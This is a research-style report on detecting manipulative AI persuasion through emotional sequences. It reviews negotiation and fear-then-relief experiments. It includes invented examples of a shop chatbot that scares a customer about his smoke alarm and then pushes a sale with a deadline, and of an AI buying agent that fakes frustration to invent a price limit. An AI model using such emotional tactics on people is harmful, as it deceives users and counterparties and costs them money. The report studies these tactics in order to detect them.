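# Detecting manipulative persuasion by AI from the emotional trajectory of a conversation

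## Manipulation, persuasion and the emotional course of a conversation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication. Manipulative persuasion by AI is an attempt to do this through conversation with an AI system, such as a chatbot, by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. Experiments on bargaining and compliance suggest that the order in which emotions appear can change what people concede or agree to. Software might therefore be able to follow the emotions in a conversation turn by turn and warn when their course looks manipulative. One obvious difficulty is that honest persuaders also frighten and comfort people.

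An invented conversation shows the emotional changes the software would follow. A man tells an online shop's chatbot that he has just moved and needs a few things for his new flat. The chatbot replies, "Congratulations! The first night in a new place is lovely." He mentions that the hall has a smoke alarm, about four years old, and names the model. The chatbot turns serious and warns him: "Please don't rely on that one. An alarm that age can fail without a sound, and you would be asleep." He writes back, "That's horrible, I had no idea." The chatbot gently reassures him: "You've caught it in time. Our best alarm tests itself every night, so you can stop worrying." He answers, "Phew, OK." The chatbot then makes its request: "If you order the £89 model in the next ten minutes, it will be with you tomorrow. Shall I put it through?"

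The assistant's messages move from warmth to alarm to reassurance, and the customer's move from cheerfulness to fear to relief. An emotional trajectory is the sequence of emotions that one or both parties express over the turns of a conversation. An emotional transition is a single step in that sequence, such as from warmth to alarm. An emotional contrast is two opposed emotions in close succession, such as fear and then relief. Compliance means that the customer says yes, whether or not he has come to believe anything new about smoke alarms.

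The same transcript could record a useful warning or a needless scare, depending on a fact from outside the conversation: how long the old model lasts. If the manufacturer gives it a working life of three years, the assistant's warning was blunt and useful. If the working life is ten years, and the shop's own product data include that figure, the assistant frightened the customer needlessly and the shop may have gained a sale.

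### Displayed, expressed and felt emotion

The alarm in the assistant's message is displayed emotion, a property of its wording. The term does not imply that the machine feels anything, and users don't seem to assume that it does. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded AI empathy as a simulation of human empathy. What the customer writes ("That's horrible") is expressed emotion. What he feels at that moment is felt emotion, which the transcript does not contain, so he may be shaken or only being polite.

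Software can read what both parties write, but it has to infer what they feel. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how accurately people and language models infer emotions from text. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, and then had strangers and five language models label the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did better than the human readers on most emotions. Relief was among the hardest emotions for both, which is a problem for a detector that looks for fear followed by relief. Agreement with what the writers felt could be even lower, because they marked what they thought their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt. However, a detector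 might do better with the context of a full conversation and models newer than the GPT-4o generation used in the study.

Newer software that has more information does better, though unevenly. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed 19 people who talked to a companion chatbot for two weeks, over 1,093 sessions, and rated their own state as they went. The system, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, estimated from the text of what they told it how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and did so fairly well (a correlation of .669 with their own ratings). It estimated arousal, or how stirred up they were, poorly (.236). Squaring those correlations shows that the estimates capture about 45 per cent of the variation in pleasantness and under 6 per cent of the variation in arousal. Eight of the 19 described times when the software got the direction of their feeling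 right but its strength wrong. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one of them said. Another began to soften her wording to stop the system exaggerating, so the emotion people express can shift once they know that software is reading it. A detector applied to the smoke-alarm conversation would probably pick up that the customer's mood dipped and recovered, but it would be much less able to tell whether he was terrified or mildly put out.

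The emotion an AI displays also does not reveal the emotion it produces in users. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), a study of a chatbot in China called Robert, found that automated scoring often tagged the bot's replies as positive, although some of the users who received them were disappointed or angry. Posts that began in a neutral or optimistic tone sometimes turned negative after Robert joined in. The study attributes this to misjudged tone and context, so a sharp emotional shift can come from tactlessness rather than manipulation.

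### What makes persuasion manipulative

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantially revised March 2026), groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason makes the category either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, the definition fits little besides subliminal advertising as people imagine it working. Taken loosely, it covers every non-rational influence, including graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule, which few people would call manipulative. Counting emotional appeals as rational can repair the definition, but it leaves open which emotional appeals are manipulative. On the trickery accounts, a manipulator leads the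 target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt, as Iago does to Othello. These accounts leave out nagging and sulking, which need not involve trickery, and the pressure accounts exist largely to cover such cases.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The standard objection is that guilt trips are manipulative even though people usually notice them. The three reply that a person who recognizes a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, so it isn't manipulation. That seems to exclude much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

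The most useful account of emotion in manipulation is Noggle's (1996). *Manipulative Actions* compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should follow a person's judgement about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of their levers away from the setting the manipulator thinks is ideal. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up possible lay-offs at Jill's workplace so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her anxiety concerns something real but irrelevant to the holidays. By contrast, someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener gives their suffering due weight is appealing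 to emotion without manipulating anyone.

Noggle concludes that no list of inherently manipulative techniques can determine whether an act is manipulative, because the same act can be playing on the emotions in one setting and moral persuasion in another. The difference depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect manipulation from outside. If Smith makes Jones angry, an observer who wants to know whether Smith acted manipulatively would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concedes that these things are very difficult to find out.

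It is not clear that a chatbot has any intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many designs and keeps those that raise sales or engagement. It could settle on methods that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. One could deny that this is manipulation because there is no intent, drop the requirement of intent, or locate the fault in carelessness about how the influence works. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists possible sources of the missing intention: the designers, the product or service, the user, or the foreseeable effect of the system. Foreseeable effect and carelessness suit a monitor best because neither requires it to infer what anyone intended.

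AI researchers have largely taken this approach. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an output manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. This report similarly defines manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's ability to reason, often covertly. Legitimate persuasion has open aims and leaves the target able to weigh the case, whether or not it stirs emotion. This definition of legitimate persuasion is deliberately broader than "rational persuasion" in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. For example, a doctor's frank and frightening talk is legitimate even if fear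 is part of what persuades the patient.

Real conversations mix rational and manipulative persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that manipulation can do. Process harm is the injury to a person's reasoning, regardless of what follows. Outcome harm is what the person suffers as a result, in money, health or anything else. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still have a harmful outcome. For example, good arguments may convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic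 to.

In the smoke-alarm conversation involving the ten-year model, the customer suffers process harm as soon as the false warning begins to influence him. His outcome harm is at most £89, and he is better off if the old alarm was faulty. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) also rank economic loss below the challenge to individual autonomy, which they call the deeper harm.

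Some philosophers doubt that process harm matters so much. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, so the manipulator has not taken away her autonomy. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. The law has also tended to focus on outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

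Whatever its moral standing, process harm is more practical to monitor than outcomes because software can look for it during the conversation. Outcomes come later and depend on circumstances that the user may never mention. For example, advice to count calories can help one person but endanger another who is already underweight.

### Tactic, aim and effect

"Manipulation" is still too vague for a detector to target. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks it down by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Someone building a conversation monitor can use a simpler division into the tactic in the message, the hidden aim behind it and the effect on the person.

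A manipulative cue is an identifiable instance of a tactic in the wording of a conversation, such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline. The emotion the AI displays is directly relevant to detecting tactics, because an appeal to fear, for example, consists largely of frightening language. But the transcript may not contain enough information to confirm that a tactic was used. A detector can identify that the shop's assistant set a ten-minute deadline, but whether the deadline was false depends on when the delivery van leaves.

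A chatbot's aim usually lies in the operator's instructions or in what its training rewarded, so emotion in the conversation can only be circumstantial evidence of it. One conversation in which alarm precedes a sales pitch proves little, but a thousand in which it always comes just before the most expensive product would be suggestive. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, separated tactics from aims in an experiment with 1,035 people. They told some chatbots to use manipulative tactics, and gave those chatbots a harmful hidden aim in some conditions and a prosocial one in others. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, designed a chat interface that labels the tactic in a flagged reply and, separately, the hidden incentive it could serve. They knew their chatbot had a harmful objective because they had given it one,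 but an outside monitor of a commercial product can't be sure of the product's aim.

Effect means what happens to the person, and researchers often measure it as belief shift, the difference between a belief before and after the conversation. The customer's own messages matter most for judging effect, and his "Phew, OK" hints that the assistant's approach is working. But sound arguments shift beliefs too, which is why Akbulut and colleagues, who tested an AI model on 10,101 people, call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They also found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

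Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation to all 1,035 conversations, then compared its verdicts with how far each person's belief had moved. The yes-or-no tests for manipulative tactics had correlations within 0.04 of zero, and a general rating of persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.137. Language models that the researchers asked directly to predict the shift reached 0.38 to 0.46. Looking for tactics can still be worthwhile, since a failed attempt at manipulation is still an attempt, but a detector that does one of these tasks well may be useless for another.

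### Sensitivity, false alarms, precision and base rate

Imagine that a detector reads 100 conversations with shopping assistants, and that investigators who know all the facts have found 10 of them manipulative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not manipulative | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of manipulative conversations that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-manipulative conversations that it flags, here 18 out of 90, or 20 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are manipulative, here 8 out of 26, or about 31 per cent. The base rate is the share of all monitored conversations that are manipulative, here 10 per cent. Precision falls as the base rate falls, even if the detector stays the same.

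Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead. This detector is right 80 times out of 100, but one that never flagged anything would be right 90 times.

The table also assumes that someone has sorted the conversations into rows, and the sorting depends on whether they judged the tactic, the aim or the effect. Someone who judged only tactics might put the smoke-alarm conversation in the top row because its language is frightening, while someone with the manufacturer's data sheet would first check whether that alarm lasts three years or ten.

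## Negotiation experiments on anger, happiness and the change between them

Bargaining experiments work well for studying emotional tactics because researchers write the emotional messages themselves and can measure the other side's concessions in points or money. Most of these experiments concern anger and happiness. A few test what happens when a negotiator changes from one to the other, and these come closest to testing emotional trajectory.

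### Angry buyers and happy buyers

In 2004, Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead published a set of experiments that many later researchers adapted. *Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam sat in separate cubicles and tried to sell a batch of mobile phones by computer. Each believed that the buyer was another student, but it was a program. The two sides had to agree on a price, a warranty period and the length of a service contract. A chart showed the seller how many points each term was worth, up to 760 in all, but the seller never saw the buyer's chart. More points meant more tickets in a prize lottery, but only sellers who reached a deal could enter it, so demanding too much was risky.

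The program made the same six offers to everyone, and their value to the seller rose slowly from 110 points to 285. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller read a message about what the buyer intended to offer next. The message also expressed anger in one group ("This offer makes me really angry") and happiness in another ("I am happy with this offer"), while a control group saw only the intended offer. The researchers added typing errors to make the messages look human. They also told the sellers that the buyer did not know the sellers could see these messages, which gave the sellers little reason to suspect a bluff.

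Between the first round and the sixth, sellers lowered their demands by an average of 210 points when the buyer was angry, 173 when the buyer expressed no emotion, and 122 when the buyer was happy. The groups began to diverge in the second round, and the gap grew in every round after that. Anger explains less than half of the difference between the angry and happy groups. The rest arose because sellers conceded less when the buyer seemed satisfied.

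Sellers with an angry buyer also reported more anger themselves and formed a much worse impression of the buyer, yet they conceded more. If they had only mirrored the buyer's anger, they should have conceded less. Van Kleef argues that they used the buyer's mood to guess the buyer's limit, the worst terms the buyer would accept. An angry buyer seems close to that limit, so the seller concedes to avoid ending up with no deal.

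A second experiment, with 103 students, tested this explanation by varying how much the buyer conceded in each round. The table shows how many points the sellers conceded on average, and their estimates of the buyer's limit on a scale from 1 to 15. A higher estimate means the buyer seemed less willing to concede.

| Buyer's own concessions | Points given up to an angry buyer | Points given up to a happy buyer | Estimated limit, angry buyer | Estimated limit, happy buyer |
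|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | 73 | 8.98 | 7.17 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 | 8.38 | 8.06 |
| Large | 208 | 166 | 7.50 | 7.38 |

When the buyer conceded very little, sellers gave up more than three times as much to an angry buyer as to a happy one. When the buyer made large concessions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sellers who were already getting a good deal had little need to study the buyer's mood. Among sellers with a stubborn buyer, the estimated limit accounted statistically for about two-fifths of the effect of emotion. That supports the explanation, but others could account for much of the effect.

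### Inference and emotional reaction

Van Kleef later built these results into a theory called emotions as social information, which holds that one person's display of emotion influences another in two ways. The observer may draw an inference, for example that an angry buyer has reached a limit. The observer may also react emotionally, with fear, resentment or liking. In a negotiation, these can have opposite effects, since inferring a limit encourages a concession and resentment discourages one. Which has more influence depends on how carefully the observer is thinking and whether the emotion seems appropriate. Later research has found similar effects for emotions expressed by face, voice or text, so the theory can reasonably be applied to chat.

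The two routes also matter for what counts as manipulation, because drawing an inference is a form of reasoning. If an angry buyer really is close to their limit, the anger gives the seller accurate information, and conceding may be sensible. If the buyer is bluffing, the seller reasons soundly from false evidence. Such a bluff fits accounts of manipulation as trickery better than accounts of it as bypassing reason.

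The emotional route can interfere with reasoning more directly. Van Kleef argued that anger openly directed at another person tends to cause fear, which narrows attention and makes thinking more rigid. A frightened negotiator may then agree without considering all the available information. A transcript with only the angry message and the concession could fit either explanation.

### Becoming angry

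*Understanding Emotional Transitions* (Filipowicz, Barsade and Melwani, 2011) compared flat emotional trajectories with changing ones in three negotiations, two by computer and one face to face. Some participants dealt with a partner who displayed the same emotion throughout, such as anger, and others with a partner who went from happy to angry or from angry to happy.

Participants accepted worse terms from a partner who went from happy to angry than from one who was angry throughout, yet formed a better impression of the partner who changed. Terms did not differ significantly between a partner who went from angry to happy and one who was happy throughout, but the partner who changed left a worse impression.

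These findings are the best reason in the negotiation research to track the order of emotions. A partner who starts out happy and becomes angry shows less anger in total than one who is angry throughout. Software that only counted angry messages would therefore rate the steadily angry partner as more concerning, even though participants conceded more to the partner who became angry.

Filipowicz and colleagues found that two processes helped explain the difference. The first was attribution, or how people explain another person's emotion. If a pleasant partner suddenly becomes angry, the obvious explanation is something that just happened, such as a poor offer. Constant anger looks more like a bad temper, which a better offer is unlikely to change. The second was emotional contagion. A partner who starts out happy can pass on some good feeling before becoming angry, and some of that feeling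 may last.

Neither process requires the partner to plan anything. A patient customer who loses her temper on the fourth request for a refund also goes from friendly to angry, and the staff may well conclude, correctly, that their own conduct made her angry.

### Alternating between emotions

*The advantages of being unpredictable* (Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues, 2013) tested how people respond to negotiators who repeatedly change their emotions. The researchers predicted that the changes would make people feel less in control of the outcome and therefore concede more.

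In their first experiment, pairs of people met face to face, and one person in each pair expressed either steady anger or alternating anger and happiness. *Crazy Like A Fox*, from Rice Business, describes the participants as management students discussing a possible business venture. The negotiators displaying the emotions followed a script that kept their proposals the same whatever they displayed. This separated a change in the negotiator's mood from a change in the offer, which earlier research on "good cop, bad cop" tactics had not done.

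In the second experiment, participants again sold mobile phones to a simulated buyer. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Emotion in Negotiations*, reports that they negotiated three issues over five rounds of offers and counteroffers. The buyer's messages were always happy, always angry, or alternating between the two. As in van Kleef's experiments, sellers conceded more to buyers who were always angry than to those who were always happy. They also conceded more to inconsistent buyers than to consistent ones. Among buyers who changed several times, those who ended negatively did better than those who ended positively.

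In the third experiment, participants read a scenario about a negotiator who was either consistently angry or alternated between anger and disappointment. The inconsistent negotiator again won larger concessions. In all three experiments, participants' feeling that they had less control helped to explain the result.

The third experiment helps identify the cause of the effect because it alternated anger with disappointment. Both are unpleasant, so the effect requires neither early friendliness nor a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant messages. Either could have explained the results if only happiness and anger had alternated. However, the participants were responding to a story, which is weaker evidence than concessions in a live negotiation. A detector that tracks only whether messages are pleasant or unpleasant could completely miss a change from anger to disappointment.

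Order seems to matter even when the emotions are the same. In an interview with INSEAD Knowledge, published as *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating*, Marwan Sinaceur said that showing happiness, then anger, then happiness, then anger worked better than the same alternation starting with anger. He advised negotiators, "Do not start with anger!" He recommended building trust first, then showing a little dissatisfaction near the end, directed at the issue. People are then more likely to think that something specific is wrong and less likely to blame the negotiator's character.

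This resembles Filipowicz and colleagues' explanation of the effect of becoming angry, but the loss of control is a different process. A person who infers a limit from a partner's anger has learned which terms are acceptable, or thinks they have, while a person who gives in because the partner's moods are unsettling may have learned nothing about the terms. Sinaceur described the concession as an excuse to end the uncertainty. Deliberately causing that uncertainty to win a concession is closer to manipulation by pressure than an honest show of dissatisfaction is.

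### When anger backfires

*Are you talking to me?!* (Steinel, van Kleef and Harinck, 2008) reversed van Kleef's original result with a small change in wording. The study gave 87 students at Leiden University the same selling task. Some sellers read "This offer makes me really angry", some read "This person makes me really angry", and others read matching happy messages about the offer or the person. Sellers conceded more to a buyer who was angry about their offer than to one who was happy with it. But they conceded less to a buyer who was angry with them personally than to one who was happy with them.

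Steinel and colleagues attribute this to how much the seller learns from the anger. Anger about an offer suggests that the terms are near the buyer's limit. Anger at the seller does not show which terms would be acceptable, so the seller has little reason to adjust them and is influenced more by resentment. An emotion classifier could correctly label both sentences "anger", but to predict the effect, a detector would also have to identify what the anger was about.

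The strength of the anger also matters. *Everything in moderation* compared different levels of anger, using messages that ranged from "the slightest bit upset" to "TOTALLY UPSET!" (Rice University, 2018). Moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger because it made the negotiator seem tough. Intense anger won smaller concessions than moderate anger because it seemed inappropriate. A detector that treated stronger emotion as a stronger sign of influence would therefore make mistakes, and the worst could be on the most effective messages.

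Anger that looks fake can also fail. Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef told students that they were selling a used car by videoconference, but showed them one of three recordings of an actor making the same offer. He was neutral in the first, recalled something that had really made him angry in the second, and put on an angry expression while staying calm in the third. According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, students who saw the convincing anger demanded less than those who saw the neutral version, while those who saw the fake anger distrusted the buyer and demanded more.

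It isn't obvious how this applies to chatbots. People generally regard a chatbot's emotion as simulated, which could make its anger as ineffective as the actor's forced expression. On the other hand, a written message has no face to give the pretence away, and people may respond to what the anger implies about the terms even if they don't believe that the machine is angry. Van Kleef's sellers thought they were dealing with a human buyer, so their behaviour can't settle the question. (Later experiments have language models bargain with emotion against each other, which leaves the human reaction open as well.)

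People who can walk away may also be harder to influence. According to Rice Business, a negotiator's changing moods probably won't have much effect on someone who already has an attractive offer from elsewhere. The sellers in the laboratory had nobody else to sell to and needed an agreement to enter the lottery, whereas a customer comparing two online shops can walk away much more easily.

The design of the experiments may have made anger look more effective than it is. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that in several well-known studies participants could not reach an impasse, although real negotiations often end in one. In experiments by Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson (2005), cited by Steinel and colleagues, negotiations could fail, and people were less likely to close a deal with someone who displayed negative emotion than with someone who displayed positive emotion. This held in a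 face-to-face dispute, an ultimatum game and a negotiation over how to divide a fixed amount. Anger can therefore get a negotiator better terms in the deals they close and still leave them worse off overall, because they close fewer deals.

A display of anger can win concessions and still provoke secret retaliation. In *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found that people made concessions to an angry opponent of equal power while secretly sabotaging that opponent. Feeling mistreated helped explain the sabotage. In a second study, people with little power conceded more to a powerful opponent who was angry, and they too retaliated in secret. A detector that analysed only the agreement would miss the resentment that accompanied the concessions.

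### The size and stability of the effects

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, confirm that anger tends to increase concessions. In *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) combined 185 results from 67 publications, covering 15,462 people. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differ.

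Anger increased concessions by an average of 0.31 standard deviations compared with a neutral display, and by 0.57 compared with happiness. Studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and adjusting for the estimated effect of those missing studies reduced the averages to 0.26 and 0.41. The gap between angry and happy buyers in van Kleef's second experiment works out at about 0.9 standard deviations, so that early result was much larger than is typical.

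The corrected effect of anger compared with neutrality is real but small. If concessions follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of people facing an angry counterpart would concede more than the typical person facing a neutral one, compared with 50 per cent if anger had no effect. A counterpart's anger would therefore be a poor predictor of how much any one person will concede.

The results also vary a good deal. In the comparison with neutral displays, about two-thirds of the variation was beyond what chance would produce. Power is probably one reason. Anger increased concessions by 0.88 standard deviations among people who had little power in the negotiation and had practically no effect on those who had a lot. When the angry person was the weaker party, anger reduced concessions. Each of these comparisons rests on only two or three results, so the exact sizes are unreliable. The pattern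 is still plausible, because people who depend on the other side have more reason to worry about its mood.

The effect of anger may also depend on culture. Anger increased concessions compared with neutrality in studies of Western participants but not, on average, in the four results from Eastern participants. *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations* had found a similar difference within the United States, where expressing anger won larger concessions from European American negotiators and smaller ones from Asian and Asian American negotiators. A further study traced the difference to norms about whether anger is appropriate in a negotiation. A detection threshold that suited one group of users could therefore fail with another.

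Expressing anger damages relationships more than it increases concessions. In the meta-analysis of 67 publications, anger worsened attitudes towards the person expressing it by 0.91 standard deviations compared with neutrality, nearly three times its uncorrected effect on concessions. It also made people feel more vengeful. Starting out happy and becoming angry later may appeal partly because it limits this damage, since Filipowicz and colleagues found that it won better terms than steady anger and left people with a better impression. If so, the target's messages might show fewer signs of annoyance when the tactic works best.

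Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues reached a similar overall conclusion in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*, from 64 published and unpublished studies conducted over three decades. Negative emotion generally increased the other side's concessions and reduced its trust. Judgements about limits and toughness helped explain the concessions, as did emotional reactions, which supports both routes in the theory of emotions as social information. The size of the effect depended on the study's design and the phase of the negotiation.

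There is much less evidence on changing emotions than on steady anger. Filipowicz and colleagues and Sinaceur and colleagues ran six experiments in total, using several methods, and their findings agree on the main point that steady anger is not the most effective display. But the average effect of steady anger turned out to be much smaller once many studies had tested it, and it would be risky to assume that the effect of a change in emotion is more stable.

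### Using the findings in a detector

A detector based on this research should record the order of the emotions, what each one is about and when the person concedes. The most important pattern to look for is early friendliness followed by moderate anger about an offer. The detector could also look for repeated changes of mood if it can tell one negative emotion from another. Commercial chatbots may rarely express outright anger, so a detector would probably have to look for milder displeasure, such as disappointment with a customer's offer. Most of the experiments provide little evidence of how well milder displeasure wins concessions.

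All of these patterns can occur in honest negotiation. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy parts from a small supplier. The agent begins warmly. When the supplier asks for £45 a part, it replies, "I'm getting frustrated with this price. We need to be at £40." The supplier agrees to £40. If the company has told the agent to pay no more than £40, the display of frustration conveys a real limit. If the company has authorized £60, the agent has invented the limit, and the supplier has lost money because of it.

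As with the smoke alarm, the transcript alone can't show whether the limit was real. A detector run by the company, but not one run by the supplier, could check the agent's instructions to find out.

The supplier's detector might work better if it checked whether the displayed emotion responds to the offers. Van Kleef's simulated buyer expressed anger after rounds one, three and five, regardless of how much the seller had just conceded. A person angry about the price would usually calm down as it improved. Anger that continues on a fixed schedule, or moods that change when the offers don't, would therefore be more suspicious than anger alone. But a capable AI system could easily match its displayed emotions to the offers, and honest people are sometimes still angry after they get what they asked for.

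Researchers scripted or staged most of the emotional displays in these experiments. This let them show how emotion affects the person receiving it, but not how often honest negotiators express the same sequence of emotions, which a detector's false-alarm rate depends on.

A cautious detector could still help without accusing anyone. Sinaceur advises people facing an unpredictable negotiator to take a break, return to the targets they set beforehand and remember that the emotion may be a performance. The first two steps are sensible whether or not the emotion is honest, so if the detector was wrong, a prompt to pause would do less harm than a warning about manipulation.

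A concession adds little evidence of manipulation, because people who negotiate expect to give something up and do so even without emotional pressure. In van Kleef's first experiment, sellers gave up 210 points to the angry buyer and 173 to the buyer who expressed no emotion.

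## Experiments on compliance after a sudden change of emotion

In several experiments, people were more likely to agree to a request after a fright that turned out to be a false alarm. The Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Ryszard Nawrat called this technique fear-then-relief. The fright has no bearing on the request, whereas a seller can learn something about the price from a buyer's anger. If the technique works the way Dolinski and Nawrat think it does, it fits the definition of manipulation better than most angry bargaining, because it catches people when they are barely thinking.

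The idea for these experiments came from police interrogations. In the version familiar from films, one officer threatens and humiliates a suspect, then leaves the room. A second officer offers coffee and a cigarette, and the suspect, who had refused to talk, starts confessing. In *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, Dolinski and Nawrat (1998) tested the same emotional sequence on ordinary people in four field experiments and one laboratory experiment.

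### Whistles and parking tickets

In the first experiment, someone blew a police whistle when a jaywalker was halfway across the road. The jaywalker looked round and saw no police officer. A researcher then asked the jaywalker to spend ten minutes filling in a questionnaire on the spot. According to *Generate This Specific Sequence of Emotions*, an extract from a popular book on persuasion, 59 per cent agreed after hearing the whistle, compared with 46 per cent of jaywalkers who had heard nothing and 41 per cent of people walking along the pavement.

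For the second experiment, the researchers put leaflets that looked like parking tickets on illegally parked cars. The leaflets were really advertisements for a hair-growth product or appeals for blood donors. Some were under the windscreen wiper, where the police leave fines, and others were taped to the door, where they don't. As each driver was about to leave, a student asked for help with a survey about traffic. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, gives the results:

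| What the driver found | Agreed to the survey |
|---|---|
| Advertisement under the wiper | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Blood appeal under the wiper | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Advertisement on the door | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Blood appeal on the door | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Nothing | 18 of 50 (36%) |

Overall, 62 per cent of the drivers who had briefly feared a fine agreed, compared with 37 per cent of the rest.

Neither fear alone nor the good mood that comes with relief explained the increase in compliance. Dolinski and Nawrat checked the first explanation by including drivers who had received a real fine, and the second by measuring positive emotion.

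The laboratory experiment described in *Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) separated fear from relief more cleanly. Researchers told some high school students that they would get mild electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. After about two minutes, an experimenter told half of these students that they would be throwing darts instead. A young woman who seemed unconnected to the study then asked each student to help with a charity event for an orphanage. The relieved students were the most willing, while those still expecting shocks were less willing than a control group who had expected darts all along. Since fear that had not lifted made people less compliant, a detector that counted frightening messages could get the effect backwards.

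The last experiment used the whistle again, this time followed by a request for money. The collector gave either no reason, an empty reason ("we have to collect as much money as possible") or a real one (a holiday camp for disabled children). The table shows how many people gave money without asking anything first, and how many asked for more information.

| Reason given | Gave at once, whistle | Gave at once, no whistle | Asked questions, whistle | Asked questions, no whistle |
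|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 11.3% | 20% | 49% |
| Empty | 76.0% | 15.1% | 8% | 57% |
| Real | 71.9% | 58.5% | – | – |

A good reason worked better than an empty one on jaywalkers who had not heard the whistle, but after the false alarm the two worked equally well, and hardly anyone questioned the empty one. The difference in how many people gave may look larger than it was, because the percentages leave out people who asked a question before giving. Even so, the whistle made far more difference when the reason was poor than when it was good.

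### A lapse in thought

Dolinski explains these results by how fear prepares people to act. A frightened person stops what they are doing, watches for danger and gets ready to freeze or run. When the threat suddenly vanishes, that response no longer makes sense, but the person has not yet settled on another. They may also be going over what nearly happened. For a moment they have little attention to spare, so they act out of habit, and most people habitually agree to small, polite requests.

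If this is right, making people think should remove the effect. Dolinski and colleagues tested this in the first experiment in *Fear-then-relief, mindlessness, and cognitive deficits* (2002). A man grabbed shoppers by the shoulder from behind as they left a shopping centre. When they turned round, they saw that he was apparently blind, with dark glasses and a white stick. To some he said only, "Oh, excuse me." He also asked others how long it was until a particular time, about three and a half hours away, so they had to do a sum. Another researcher then asked the shoppers to spend five minutes filling in a questionnaire. Of those who had only been scared, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 30 per cent of those who had also done the sum and 30 per cent of shoppers who had never met the man.

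A second experiment produced a similar pattern when the man asked, "Excuse me, is that you?", which made people stop and work out whether they knew him. In the other two experiments, people who had just felt relief were slower to spot a face whose expression differed from the rest and solved fewer arithmetic problems. These experiments also help rule out guilt as the whole explanation. The jaywalkers and illegally parked drivers might have wanted to make up for breaking a rule, but the shoppers had done nothing wrong.

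The shopping-centre experiment had no group that did the sum without the scare. Jorrit Geertzema, a student at Twente University in the Netherlands, added one when repeating the procedure with 185 shoppers in *There is More to Social Influence Techniques Than Meets the Ear* (2007). Sellers asked the shoppers to buy one-euro postcards for Amnesty International to send to political prisoners, and acted either lively and smiling or subdued and downcast.

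Overall, the scare had no significant effect. It worked only when the seller was lively and the shopper had not done the sum. Those shoppers bought an average of 0.57 cards, compared with 0.17 among those not scared. With a subdued seller, the figures were 0.23 with a scare and 0.19 without. Doing the sum after the scare reduced purchases from a lively seller to 0.21 cards, as the lapse-of-thought account predicts. But that account does not explain why shoppers who did the sum without a scare bought 0.50 cards from a lively seller. Geertzema suggested that helping the blind man might have made them more willing to help again. With only about 23 people in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference.

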